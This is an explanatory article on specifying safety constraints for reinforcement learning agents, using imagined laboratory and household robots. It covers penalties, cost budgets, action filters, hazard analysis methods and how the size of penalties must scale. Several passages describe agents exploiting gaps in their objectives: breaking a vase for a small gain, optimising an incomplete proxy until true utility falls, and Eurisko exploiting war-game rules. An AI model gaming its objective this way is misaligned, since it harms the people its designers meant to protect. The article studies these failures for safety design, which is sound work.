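# Specifying safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents, and how penalty design scales

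## Rewards, penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, without being shown the correct action. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring larger rewards. Engineers have applied the method to games, industrial control and robots. A harm influences what a robot learns only if it lowers the reward or a separate rule forbids it, so someone has to specify the harm in the reward or in a rule.

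We can illustrate the vocabulary with two imaginary robots. One stores reagents (the chemicals used in a reaction) in a chemistry laboratory and mixes them on request. The other carries objects between rooms in a home, mostly cups and laundry, but occasionally a pan of hot soup.

### The basic terms

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices. Everything it acts on is the *environment*, which by convention includes the robot's own arm and motors. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*. For the household robot, this might be its position, the object in its gripper, and where the furniture and people are. The agent picks an *action*, such as moving ten centimetres forward. The environment then moves to a new state, usually partly by chance, and the agent receives a single number, the *reward*. One run from start to finish, such as one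 delivery or one mixing order, is an *episode*.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: it assigns a probability to every available action in every state. Learning means changing the policy. The quantity to maximise is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all the rewards in the episode, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

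The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Only the next reward or two matter when $\gamma$ is near 0, while rewards far in the future count almost in full when it is near 1. Because every step involves chance, the objective is the average return a policy would earn, called its *expected return* $J(\pi)$. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) formalize this setting as a *Markov decision process*, the field's standard mathematical model, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor.

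Suppose the household robot earns 10 for delivering a cup and 0 at every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it moves in a straight line, it breaks a vase in its path and delivers the cup at step 20, for a return of $10 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 8.18. Going around the vase takes four more steps and reduces the return to about 7.86. Training therefore favours breaking the vase, because the return is 0.32 higher. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that an agent whose objective covers one part of a large environment may cause major disruption in the rest for a tiny advantage in its task.

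The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that the task did not require. The vase in the robot's path is a *hazard*, which here means any state, action or combination of circumstances that can lead to harm. The *safety specification* is everything the designer has written or trained to tell the agent what it must not do. In the example the specification is empty, so the vase is an *omitted hazard*, meaning one that no part of the specification mentions.

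The reward function depends on the state and the action, so it can respond only to what the state contains. If the laboratory robot's state includes the label on each flask but not the residue from the previous mixture, no penalty, however large, can specifically target pouring acid onto that residue. Choosing what to include in the state is therefore a safety decision.

### One requirement in three places

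Both robots need the rule "do not touch a person". A designer can put it in the reward, in a separate cost, or in a check on the robot's actions.

A *penalty* is a negative term that enters the reward when a hazard occurs. Its *penalty weight* $w$ sets how much it counts against the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w \cdot \text{contact}$$

Here "contact" is 1 in any step when the robot touches someone, and 0 otherwise. Robots that cross crowds commonly learn from rewards of this kind. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot receives +10 for reaching its goal and −20 for contact with a person. When the nearest person is closer than 0.25 (in the simulator's units of distance), the robot loses ten times the shortfall, which is 1.5 at a distance of 0.1 and nearly 2.5 just before contact. Otherwise, it receives 4 for each unit of progress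 towards the goal. It also loses 0.025 at every step.

An older formula, in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), has much the same form with different numbers: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for contact, and a small penalty that begins at a distance of 0.2. The contact penalty is a quarter of the goal reward in the older design and twice the goal reward in the newer one. If contact also ends the episode, the robot loses the goal reward as well, and the two designs differ less. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes the −0.25 as a strong negative reward, but whether it is strong depends on the other terms in the sum.

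Even the order of the cases matters. The 2018 formula tests for contact first and then for arrival. The 2026 formula lists arrival first, and its conditions overlap, so a robot that reaches its goal and touches someone in the same step satisfies both. If the cases are read from the top, that robot receives +10. The program behind the formula may well test for contact first, but the formula alone doesn't show this, and a second engineer who copied it could end up with a different safety requirement.

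The second place is a *cost function*, a signal that measures unsafe behaviour and stays separate from the reward. The designer gives it a *budget* $d$, the most cost that the constraint allows:

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

For the touching rule, the cost $c$ is 1 in a step with contact and 0 otherwise, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost in an episode. If $d = 0.01$, with no discounting, the robot may average at most one step of contact per hundred episodes. The designer doesn't have to decide how many delivered cups would make up for a bruise. A problem of this form, in which the agent maximises reward among the policies whose costs stay within their limits, is called a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP).

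Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, use this form for a robot that follows one person through a crowd. Their cost for human safety measures how deeply the robot intrudes into a zone around each pedestrian, which widens where the system's predictions of that pedestrian's movement are unreliable. Obstacles have a separate cost and budget. A third cost holds the robot's following distance at a chosen level instead of below a limit, because a robot that crowds the person it follows is also a nuisance. Gong and colleagues argue that a budget has a direct meaning in behaviour, whereas the trade-off in a weighted sum is implicit in the ratios between the weights. Their argument is convincing for a count of touches but less so for a total of intrusion depths over an episode, which a designer still has to translate into something a pedestrian would notice.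 Their reward also keeps a term for collisions, so the safety requirement appears in both the reward and the constraints, which is mathematically permissible.

Costs can measure many other things. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes costs for speeding, for leaving a permitted region and for touching the ground with the wrong limb, all with an adjustable budget.

A budget on an average leaves room for a bad day: one episode with heavy contact can hide among hundreds without any. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this from a limit that must hold at every single time step, and note that designers often enforce the stricter kind with a mechanism outside the learning process. That mechanism is the third place. An *action filter*, which many papers call a shield, checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it breaks a rule. For the touching rule the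 check could read:

$$\text{carry out } a \text{ only if } R(a) \cap H = \varnothing, \text{ otherwise brake}$$

$R(a)$ contains every point that the robot could occupy while it carries out the action and then stops. $H$ contains every point that any part of the person's body could reach in the same time. If the two sets share no point, the robot and the person cannot touch before the robot stops. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applies this idea to a robot arm, using a planner that substitutes a safe movement whenever the agent proposes an unsafe one. $H$ is bounded only if we assume that people have a top speed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, give 1.6 metres per second for each body part as an example.

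Penalties and costs act through learning, so the policy improves only after the agent has run into the hazard. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on deploying these systems, gives the example of a delivery robot that hits people while exploring and receives the negative reward only afterwards. Training in a simulator removes most of that problem, as long as the simulator resembles the building. A filter works from the first step. But all three forms depend on measuring the distance between the robot and the nearest person, so they all fail if the sensors miss a toddler behind the sofa. Thumm and colleagues explicitly assume that the system can measure the person's pose with bounded error and delay.

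An engineer can also implement a safety rule flawlessly when the rule itself is wrong. A household robot that hands people cups will eventually brush someone's finger, and one that brakes whenever a finger could come near will never hand over a cup. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace the requirement to avoid contact with a requirement to avoid hurting the person through contact. Their filter permits contact if the moving part carries too little energy to cause pain or injury to the body part it might meet, and it applies a stricter limit where the robot could clamp the person against something.

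### A wrong specification and a failure to learn

Suppose the household robot bumps into a child in the hallway. The collision may have either of two causes, which look the same from outside but need different repairs.

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In a *specification failure*, the designer wrote the wrong objective, and the agent would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In a *learning failure*, the objective was right, but the agent acted badly because it had too little training data or poorly chosen data, or because its model was too limited to represent what it needed. A useful test is whether the best possible policy, judged only by the written objective, would have done the same thing. If so, the accident is a specification failure.

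If a robot detects contact only through a bumper at the height of an adult's thigh, it can hit a shorter child and the log will record no collision. The specification is wrong, because even a perfect policy under it could hit small children without penalty. In a different case, the bumper works and the log records the full penalty, but the robot trained only in homes without children and never encountered a person darting out of a doorway. Here a better policy existed by the designer's own measure, but the agent did not find it.

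The log does not always distinguish a failure to learn from a failure in the specification. In the vase example, suppose the penalty is 0.2. A robot that takes the straight line breaks the vase at step 10 and loses about 0.18 after discounting, but still earns 8.00, compared with 7.86 for going around. The robot has learned the path with the higher return, but the log records one broken vase after another, each with its penalty, so it looks as if the robot has not learned. The failure is in the specification, because the penalty weight is too small.

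More training and more varied data can fix a learning failure, but not a wrong specification. They can even make matters worse when the specification is wrong, because a more capable agent finds more cases where the written objective differs from the intended one.

Amodei and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the designer can judge outcomes correctly but cannot do so often. A chemist could check any one mixture that the laboratory robot proposes, but not ten thousand of them, so the robot trains mostly on a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as the colour of the liquid. By the test above, this is a specification failure whenever the stand-in misleads the agent, even though the chemist could have judged the mixtures correctly.

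### The question from 2016

Amodei and colleagues introduce their problem with a robot that moves a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. They also ask whether a cleaning robot can avoid harming its surroundings "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb". In OpenAI's accompanying post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the question is whether a robot can move an object and break nothing "without manually programming a separate penalty for each possible bad behavior".

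Neither wording means that an agent should have no safety specification. In *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Sodhani (2018) concludes from the vase example that the designer has to state the safety criteria along with the task. It is still unclear how much the designer must specify, and whether the specification can cover harms the designer did not think of.

Amodei and colleagues see reason to look for a general method of avoiding side effects, rather than only handling them separately for each robot, because side effects resemble one another across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might transfer to the other. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room may already reflect what people want. They do not think a general method would replace extensive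 testing or careful thought about how each particular system could fail.

The argument from resemblance suits the household robot better than the laboratory robot. Furniture is much the same in most homes, although even there some effects are acceptable and others are not. *Social Impact* notes that a delivery robot must not run over cats but can hardly avoid ants. In the laboratory, the robot's task is to change the contents of beakers, and it makes the same movement whether the mixture is harmless or dangerous. Bleach and acid are each safe enough in their bottles, but they release chlorine gas when mixed. A separate penalty for each dangerous chemical would miss this hazard, because it comes from the combination.

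## Listing the hazards and counting how the list grows

A designer can't penalise a robot for pouring acid onto bleach until someone notices that the robot might do it. Engineers had procedures for finding such hazards long before they trained robots by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) notes that international standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 12100 require a thorough hazard analysis before a safety-critical system goes into service. Much of this work is expert judgement with a checklist, but analysts also use more structured methods such as HAZOP and STPA.

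### Finding the hazards

Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical process industries, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) traces it to work by Lawley in 1974. The analyst uses a fixed set of guide words to ask what would happen if each step of a process departed from the designer's intention. For the instruction "add 5 millilitres of acid to flask B", the guide word "more" prompts the analyst to consider adding 50 millilitres, and "other than" prompts them to consider using the wrong bottle. "As well as" prompts them to consider whether the flask already holds something, such as bleach from the previous order, which could react with the acid to release chlorine. The analyst can therefore find this hazard without having thought of chlorine first. The 2022 paper revises the guide words for systems with machine-learning components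 and tries them on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the accidents. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes its five steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of which part controls which. Third, the analyst goes through every control action and identifies when it would be unsafe: if it were missing, came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, stopped too soon or went on too long. The analyst then works out why each of these might happen and writes requirements to prevent it. STPA uses "hazard" only for states of the whole system and calls a dangerous action an "unsafe control action", though both are hazards in the broader sense.

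The second step is awkward for a reinforcement learning agent, because a single neural network may do the work of several parts, leaving little to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into phases and test the trained agent in each one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also extends STPA, adding causes of failure inside the learned model, but it rates the time and cost of the extended method as high and those of ordinary STPA as low.

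### Turning an entry into a measurement

A hazard on paper does nothing to an agent until a sensor or simulator can detect it. Senczyszyn and colleagues worked through this step for a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They listed four losses, from injury to a failed mission, and three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. For the first hazard they had a number to work with, a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. A laser range sensor measures the distance $d$ to the obstacle, and the test score includes

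$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{0.25 - d}{0.25}$$

The penalty is 0 at the limit, −3 at a distance of 0.1 metres and −5 on contact. The formula must apply only inside the limit, since at 0.5 metres it would otherwise give a bonus of 5.

In 20 flights past a single tree without wind, the drone always reached the other side but broke the separation limit on the way. The 100% success rate alone would not have revealed this. In a wind of 9 metres per second, the success rate fell to 55%. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added a separation penalty to the training reward, along with practice in wind, but left the results for later work. Their case therefore shows how to turn a hazard into a penalty, but not whether the penalty worked. Both of their system-level constraints concern separation, and neither specifically covers the hazard of excessive manoeuvring, so even careful analysts can list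 a hazard and then omit it from the specification.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. They found six hazards and wrote a constraint for each. They also wrote four "soft" constraints, conditions that are desirable but not strictly enforced, for use in training the agent. One requires the follower's nose to stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The separation is

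$$D\cos|\theta| - \ell_{\text{lead}} - \ell_{\text{follow}}$$

where $D$ is the horizontal distance between the two reported positions, $\theta$ is the follower's angle off the leader's tail, and the two lengths account for the parts of the aircraft between those positions and the tail and nose. A simulator can compute this at every time step. Jet wash, the turbulent air behind the leader, was harder. Hobbs and colleagues replaced it with a zone of 50 feet around the leader's track over the last 60 seconds, which they call an oversimplification. An agent trained on this constraint learns to avoid the track, and a crosswind can carry the turbulence somewhere else.

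Results after retraining are available for a medical example, the AI Clinician. This reinforcement learning system recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used a safety method for machine learning related to HAZOP and STPA, and drew four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature. Each hazard combines a patient's condition with a dose. One is giving no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour when the mean arterial pressure is below 55 mm Hg. They gave every such decision in the training records a penalty of 30 points.

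Across 984,269 recorded decision points, human clinicians made one of the unsafe decisions 21,489 times. The original agent recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained agent 18,929 times, about 6% less often. The penalties changed the agent's recommendations but were far from eliminating the hazards. The measurements used to define the hazards are also only proxies. Festor and colleagues point out that medicine has no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and that central venous pressure, which two of their hazards rely on, is a poor indicator of a patient's fluid volume.

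*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes measurements that would be available for the laboratory robot. Its mobile robot chemist does not use reinforcement learning for these checks, but a designer could use the same signals as costs. A gas sensor stops the robot when organic vapours exceed a threshold. An image classifier decides whether anything is wrong, and if so, a second model chooses a label such as a spill or a badly capped vial. This order lets the robot stop for an anomaly before anyone has to name it, whereas the second model needs a list of possible labels. The gas module is less help with bleach and acid, because its listed readings include organic vapours, carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrogen, but not chlorine.

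### Counting the combinations

Some parts of a hazard list grow slowly. In the formation flight, the leader sends the follower a position report with many variables, and each variable may be inaccurate or missing. Hobbs and colleagues wrote six standard requirements for an inaccurate value and three for a missing one, each with a blank for the variable's name. Ten variables would give 90 entries, and twenty would give 180. This is *linear* growth, in which every new item adds the same amount of work.

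Combinations grow faster. With 50 reagents on the shelf, the robot can choose the first in 50 ways and the second in 49, and dividing by two because the order does not matter gives

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}225 \text{ pairs}$$

There are 19,600 possible triples. A pair may be safe when cold and dangerous when hot, so the designer might distinguish three temperature bands. The hazard may also depend on which of ten tasks the robot is doing, since stirring a mixture is different from sealing it in a tube. The pairs alone then become $1{,}225 \times 3 \times 10 = 36{,}750$ cases. The order of pouring can matter too (chemists add acid to water, never water to strong acid), which doubles the count.

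Order matters for the household robot's cases, because holding a pan of soup above a laptop is a different hazard from holding a laptop above a pan of soup. With 100 objects and five relations such as "held above" and "placed on", there are $100 \times 99 \times 5 = 49{,}500$ cases.

| What the designer lists | Formula | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | Growth in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reagents | $n$ | 50 | 100 | linear |
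| Pairs of reagents | $n(n-1)/2$ | 1,225 | 4,950 | polynomial (quadratic) |
| Pairs, three temperatures, ten tasks | $15n(n-1)$ | 36,750 | 148,500 | polynomial (quadratic) |
| Triples of reagents | $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ | 19,600 | 161,700 | polynomial (cubic) |
| Ordered pairs of objects, five relations | $5n(n-1)$ | 12,250 | 49,500 | polynomial (quadratic) |
| Mixtures of two or more reagents | $2^n-n-1$ | about $10^{15}$ | about $10^{30}$ | exponential |

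The word "combinatorial" is often used for very different kinds of growth. Doubling the number of reagents gives about four times as many pairs (quadratic growth) and about eight times as many triples (cubic growth). Both kinds of growth are *polynomial*, because the number of reagents is raised to a fixed power. The growth is *exponential* only if the robot may combine any number of reagents. Each new reagent then roughly doubles the list, and no team of chemists could judge every mixture that could be made from 50 reagents.

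The list can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, even when the robot never mixes more than two reagents. Temperature multiplied the list by three. Four more conditions with three levels each, such as concentration, humidity, light and stirring speed, multiply it by $3^4 = 81$, from 36,750 cases to 2,976,750. The list grows only quadratically with the number of reagents, so the number of conditions may be the bigger concern for a designer.

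Combining two domains creates pairs that are on neither domain's list. The 50 reagents form 1,225 pairs and the 100 household objects form 4,950, for a total of 6,175. A robot that works with both sets has 11,175 pairs to consider, because each reagent can also come into contact with each household object. Experts on laboratories or on homes might not think of these 5,000 additional pairs.

Someone has to judge each of the 36,750 entries, which is harder than storing them on a computer. At ten minutes each, a chemist would need about 204 hours for the 1,225 plain pairs and 6,125 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, for the 36,750 cases. Giving every dangerous case its own penalty weight would add the work of tuning the weights against one another.

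### What an omission costs

Someone who checks 36,750 cases will miss a few. How much this matters depends on what the agent gains from the omitted hazards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model in which a designer can tell a robot about only some of the things people value.

The world has $L$ attributes, each a number $s_i$ with a minimum value $b_i$. People's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Physical limits restrict the world to states with $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches its limit, no attribute can increase unless another decreases. The designer gives the robot a *proxy utility* that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The robot changes the world gradually and, given enough time, pushes the proxy as high as the limits allow.

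The first theorem covers the case where the world settles into a final state. Every attribute the proxy leaves out then ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when it is not. The condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is *compact*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any $u$, however low, and any incomplete proxy, optimisation ends with utility no higher than $u$, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The guarantee holds only under this condition. Compactness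 follows from a set of assumptions that includes diminishing returns, which means that people gain less utility from devoting further resources to an attribute when they already have more of it.

Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and utility rises to 20, its maximum. The robot keeps going because the proxy can still grow, until revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. Utility is now 14.1, lower than at the start. A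 designer who tested the system only while utility was rising would have approved it.

The damage was also limited because the attributes could not fall below zero. Utility becomes arbitrarily low only if an omitted attribute can fall very far, and the air in a laboratory fits this condition better than a vase does. The model also assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. The vase in the robot's path does compete with the task, because sparing it takes four extra steps, but leaving a vase in the next room alone takes none. The theorem therefore applies only to omissions that a strong optimiser can exploit, and does not predict that a robot will bring about every omitted hazard.

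The result holds even if only one attribute is missing, since $J$ can be $L-1$. But one attribute can cover many entries in a hazard list. Hundreds of reagent pairs could harm a single attribute, air quality, and a reward that fell with the concentration of any toxic gas would cover them all if the robot could measure that concentration.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of both. The first is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from changing any of a large and unknown set of attributes.

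The second remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. In the worst case this gives no benefit, because a robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first revision, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when this serves the proxy. The designer can then include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. On the website, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy was the right choice then. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop or change the objective. This approach works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often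 the designer revises the proxy.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model if we also assume that $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex. The lesson for a hazard list is to keep revising it while the robot works and to limit how much the robot can change between revisions.

### Closing one route at a time

Revising a list of hazards can go badly if each revision forbids only the last thing that went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that this problem is foreseeable, and *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the argument. An optimiser finds that $X$ is the best option. The designers dislike $X$ and add a penalty $P$ that they believe excludes it and everything like it. The next-best option may then be $X'$, the strategy most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$.

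The laboratory robot earns 10 points for each acidified solution and loses 1 for every minute it takes. The flask contains bleach residue, and rinsing it takes two minutes. Using hydrochloric acid without rinsing takes three minutes and earns 7 points, while rinsing first earns 5. The designer discovers that hydrochloric acid on bleach releases chlorine gas and sets a penalty of 20 for it. Sulphuric acid is stored further away, so using it without rinsing takes three and a half minutes and earns 6.5, which is still more than the 5 for rinsing. If the designer penalises that too, using nitric acid without rinsing takes four minutes and earns 6. The robot rinses the flask only after a third penalty, because the first two did not change its reason for skipping the rinse, which was to save two minutes.

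The robot need not be malicious or understand that anyone wants to stop it. But the argument holds only if the robot's search is good enough to find the alternatives and there are too many for the designer to check. In noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid a move and inspect every remaining one. That would be much harder in a laboratory with 36,750 cases.

A comment under the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game and exploited the rules for fuel tenders, the supply ships held back from battle, by having damaged warships swap places with them. The organisers changed the rules, but in Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This is a single case from a game,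 reported by the program's author.

The post imagines a cleaning robot whose designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and proposes that the robot should learn the general rule from these patches. Another commenter objects that nobody would write such narrow patches, since a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that other breakages are fine. This objection seems right for vases, because the general rule is obvious. But with the acids, a designer has to know why the first mixture was dangerous to see how general the rule should be, and the nearest unblocked strategy is most troublesome where people lack that knowledge.

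### Are most combinations harmless?

The counts above are of cases to consider, most of which may be safe. For example, a spoon placed on a towel needs no penalty. The dangerous cases may also share a few causes, in which case the list of hazards is short even if there are many combinations.

STPA partly supports this reply. Hobbs and colleagues note that the accident model behind the method uses fewer than a dozen high-level hazards, and their own analysis has six. They also list 14 common scenarios, several of which lead to more than one hazard. For instance, losing the satellite positioning signal can contribute to a collision, a departure from permitted airspace and a failed mission. Failing to record any signal would also be a hazard, and they wrote this down once for the whole system instead of once per signal. But even with six hazards and a requirement as short as "Maintain separation",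 the analysts still had to trace how each signal could go wrong.

The same reasoning reduces the number of triples to list. If 5% of the 1,225 reagent pairs, or about 61, are dangerous, they could account for up to 2,928 dangerous triples, since each pair belongs to 48. A designer who has forbidden the 61 pairs need not list any of those triples, only the hazards that require all three ingredients. Soup, a tablecloth and a toddler form such a hazard in the home. A pan of soup on a tablecloth is safe enough, and so is a toddler near a tablecloth with nothing on it, or near a bare table with the soup out of reach. When all three are present, the toddler can pull the soup down.

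Festor and colleagues report how often some real hazards arise, though for intensive-care patients and not for reagents or household objects. Very high blood pressure, the setting for one of their hazards, occurred in 12.1% of the recorded decision points, and clinicians gave the maximum vasopressor dose in only 2.5% of those. Low blood pressure together with low central venous pressure occurred just 661 times in 984,269, but in 356 of those cases the patient received no fluids, which Festor and colleagues classify as unsafe. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, since the patients tended to be less ill. Still, people and agents do not necessarily handle a rare situation well, and an agent has few examples of it to learn from. The data cover only the four hazards that the experts had chosen, so we cannot tell from them how many others exist.

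When few pairs are dangerous, the list of penalties is short, but a chemist may still have to consider all 1,225 pairs to find the 61 that belong on it. If she finds 58, she has missed only three, or about 0.24% of all pairs. A robot that chose pairs at random would still have a 91% chance of mixing at least one of those three within a thousand orders. A trained robot does not choose at random. If one of the three saves time, the robot may use it on every order, and if none does, it may never use them. The fraction of combinations that are dangerous is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an optimiser.

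The argument for alarm is weak when it treats all 36,750 cases as separate dangers, but much stronger when it concerns a few omissions that happen to earn the agent reward. Knowing which hazards share a cause helps the designer with both the number of cases and the omissions. If the 50 reagents fall into ten reactivity groups, the chemist has to judge only 55 combinations, counting each group with itself, which takes about nine hours instead of 204. But a wrong judgement about one group applies to every reagent in it.

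## Choosing the size of the penalties

Listing a hazard does not change the agent's behavior if the penalty is too small. A penalty of 0.2 did not stop the household robot from breaking the vase, because going around it lowers the return by 0.32. The vase breaks at step 10, where discounting reduces a penalty of $w$ to $0.90w$. The robot goes around the vase if $0.90w$ exceeds 0.32, so $w$ must be above about 0.36.

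A cautious designer might choose 1,000 instead. This does no harm if the robot can always get past the vase without touching it. But suppose its arm is unsteady and clips the vase on one trip in a hundred even when the robot goes around, at about step 12. The penalty for a careful robot then averages $0.01 \times 0.89 \times 1{,}000 = 8.9$ per trip, which is more than the 7.86 it earns from the delivery, so the best policy is to stay in the kitchen. In this example, any weight between 0.36 and roughly 890 produces careful deliveries.

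A large penalty can also slow learning, even if it is well below the size that would change which policy is best. A robot that has lost 500 points beside the vase may avoid that half of the room, including the clear path through it, and need many more attempts to discover that the path is safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compares four penalties for breaking a constraint: 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The controller earned the highest return with a penalty of 0.1. This comparison measures performance, and a different penalty may prevent the most harm.

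In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the conventional agents used for comparison lose a fixed amount whenever their next state is outside the safe set. One version had a penalty of 1 and another had a penalty of 1,000. For the task with a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), these agents started from a policy that could already follow the flight path, to avoid poor exploration early in training. An agent that has to learn the task and the penalty together doesn't have that advantage.

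### Deriving a penalty that is large enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards and the delay before harm occurs, rather than finding one by trial and error. In the paper's example, a car approaching a pedestrian reaches a point where it is too close and too fast to stop. The collision hasn't happened yet, but it is certain, and the paper calls such a state *irrecoverable*. The designer specifies only the collision itself, and the agent has to learn which states make it inevitable.

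They assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to the harm within $H$ steps. They also change the environment so that an agent that reaches the harmful state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step. All other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each action in a given state has only one possible result.

Consider the best that could follow an unsafe action. The agent collects $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever, which gives a return of

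$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid harm forever, so even if it receives the lowest reward at every step, it earns $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to be better if this worst case exceeds the best case for the unsafe action. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

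With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound on $C$ is small for short delays, but $C$ is a penalty applied at every remaining step. If the episode instead ends at the moment of harm, a single penalty must be $C/(1-\gamma)$, or $100C$, to have the same effect.

| Steps until the harm, $H$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
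| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

For comparison, an agent that received the top reward at every step forever would earn 100.

The bound rises steeply because $\gamma^H$ is in the denominator. When the agent chooses its action, a harm $H$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^H$ of its full size, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each additional 69 steps of delay halves the harm's weight and doubles the penalty needed.

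The laboratory robot could easily face such a delay. Suppose it takes one action per second and seals a tube in which a reaction slowly gives off gas. If the tube bursts 500 seconds later, a penalty that reliably prevents spills may have almost no influence on the decision to seal it. The designer could reduce the delay to one step by penalising the sealing instead of the bursting, but would need to know which mixtures give off gas. Raising the discount factor also helps. At 0.999, the bound for 500 steps falls from 151 to 0.65, and the one-time penalty falls from about 15,100 to 649. However, agents that look further ahead are usually harder to train.

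The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far too high because it allows for an unsafe path that earns the maximum reward at every step and a safe path that earns the minimum. For the vase, the rewards range from 0 to 10, and the robot can swerve until the last moment, so $H$ is 1. The formula then gives a single penalty of about 10, nearly thirty times the 0.36 that was enough. A designer who knows only the range of the rewards would have to use the larger penalty.

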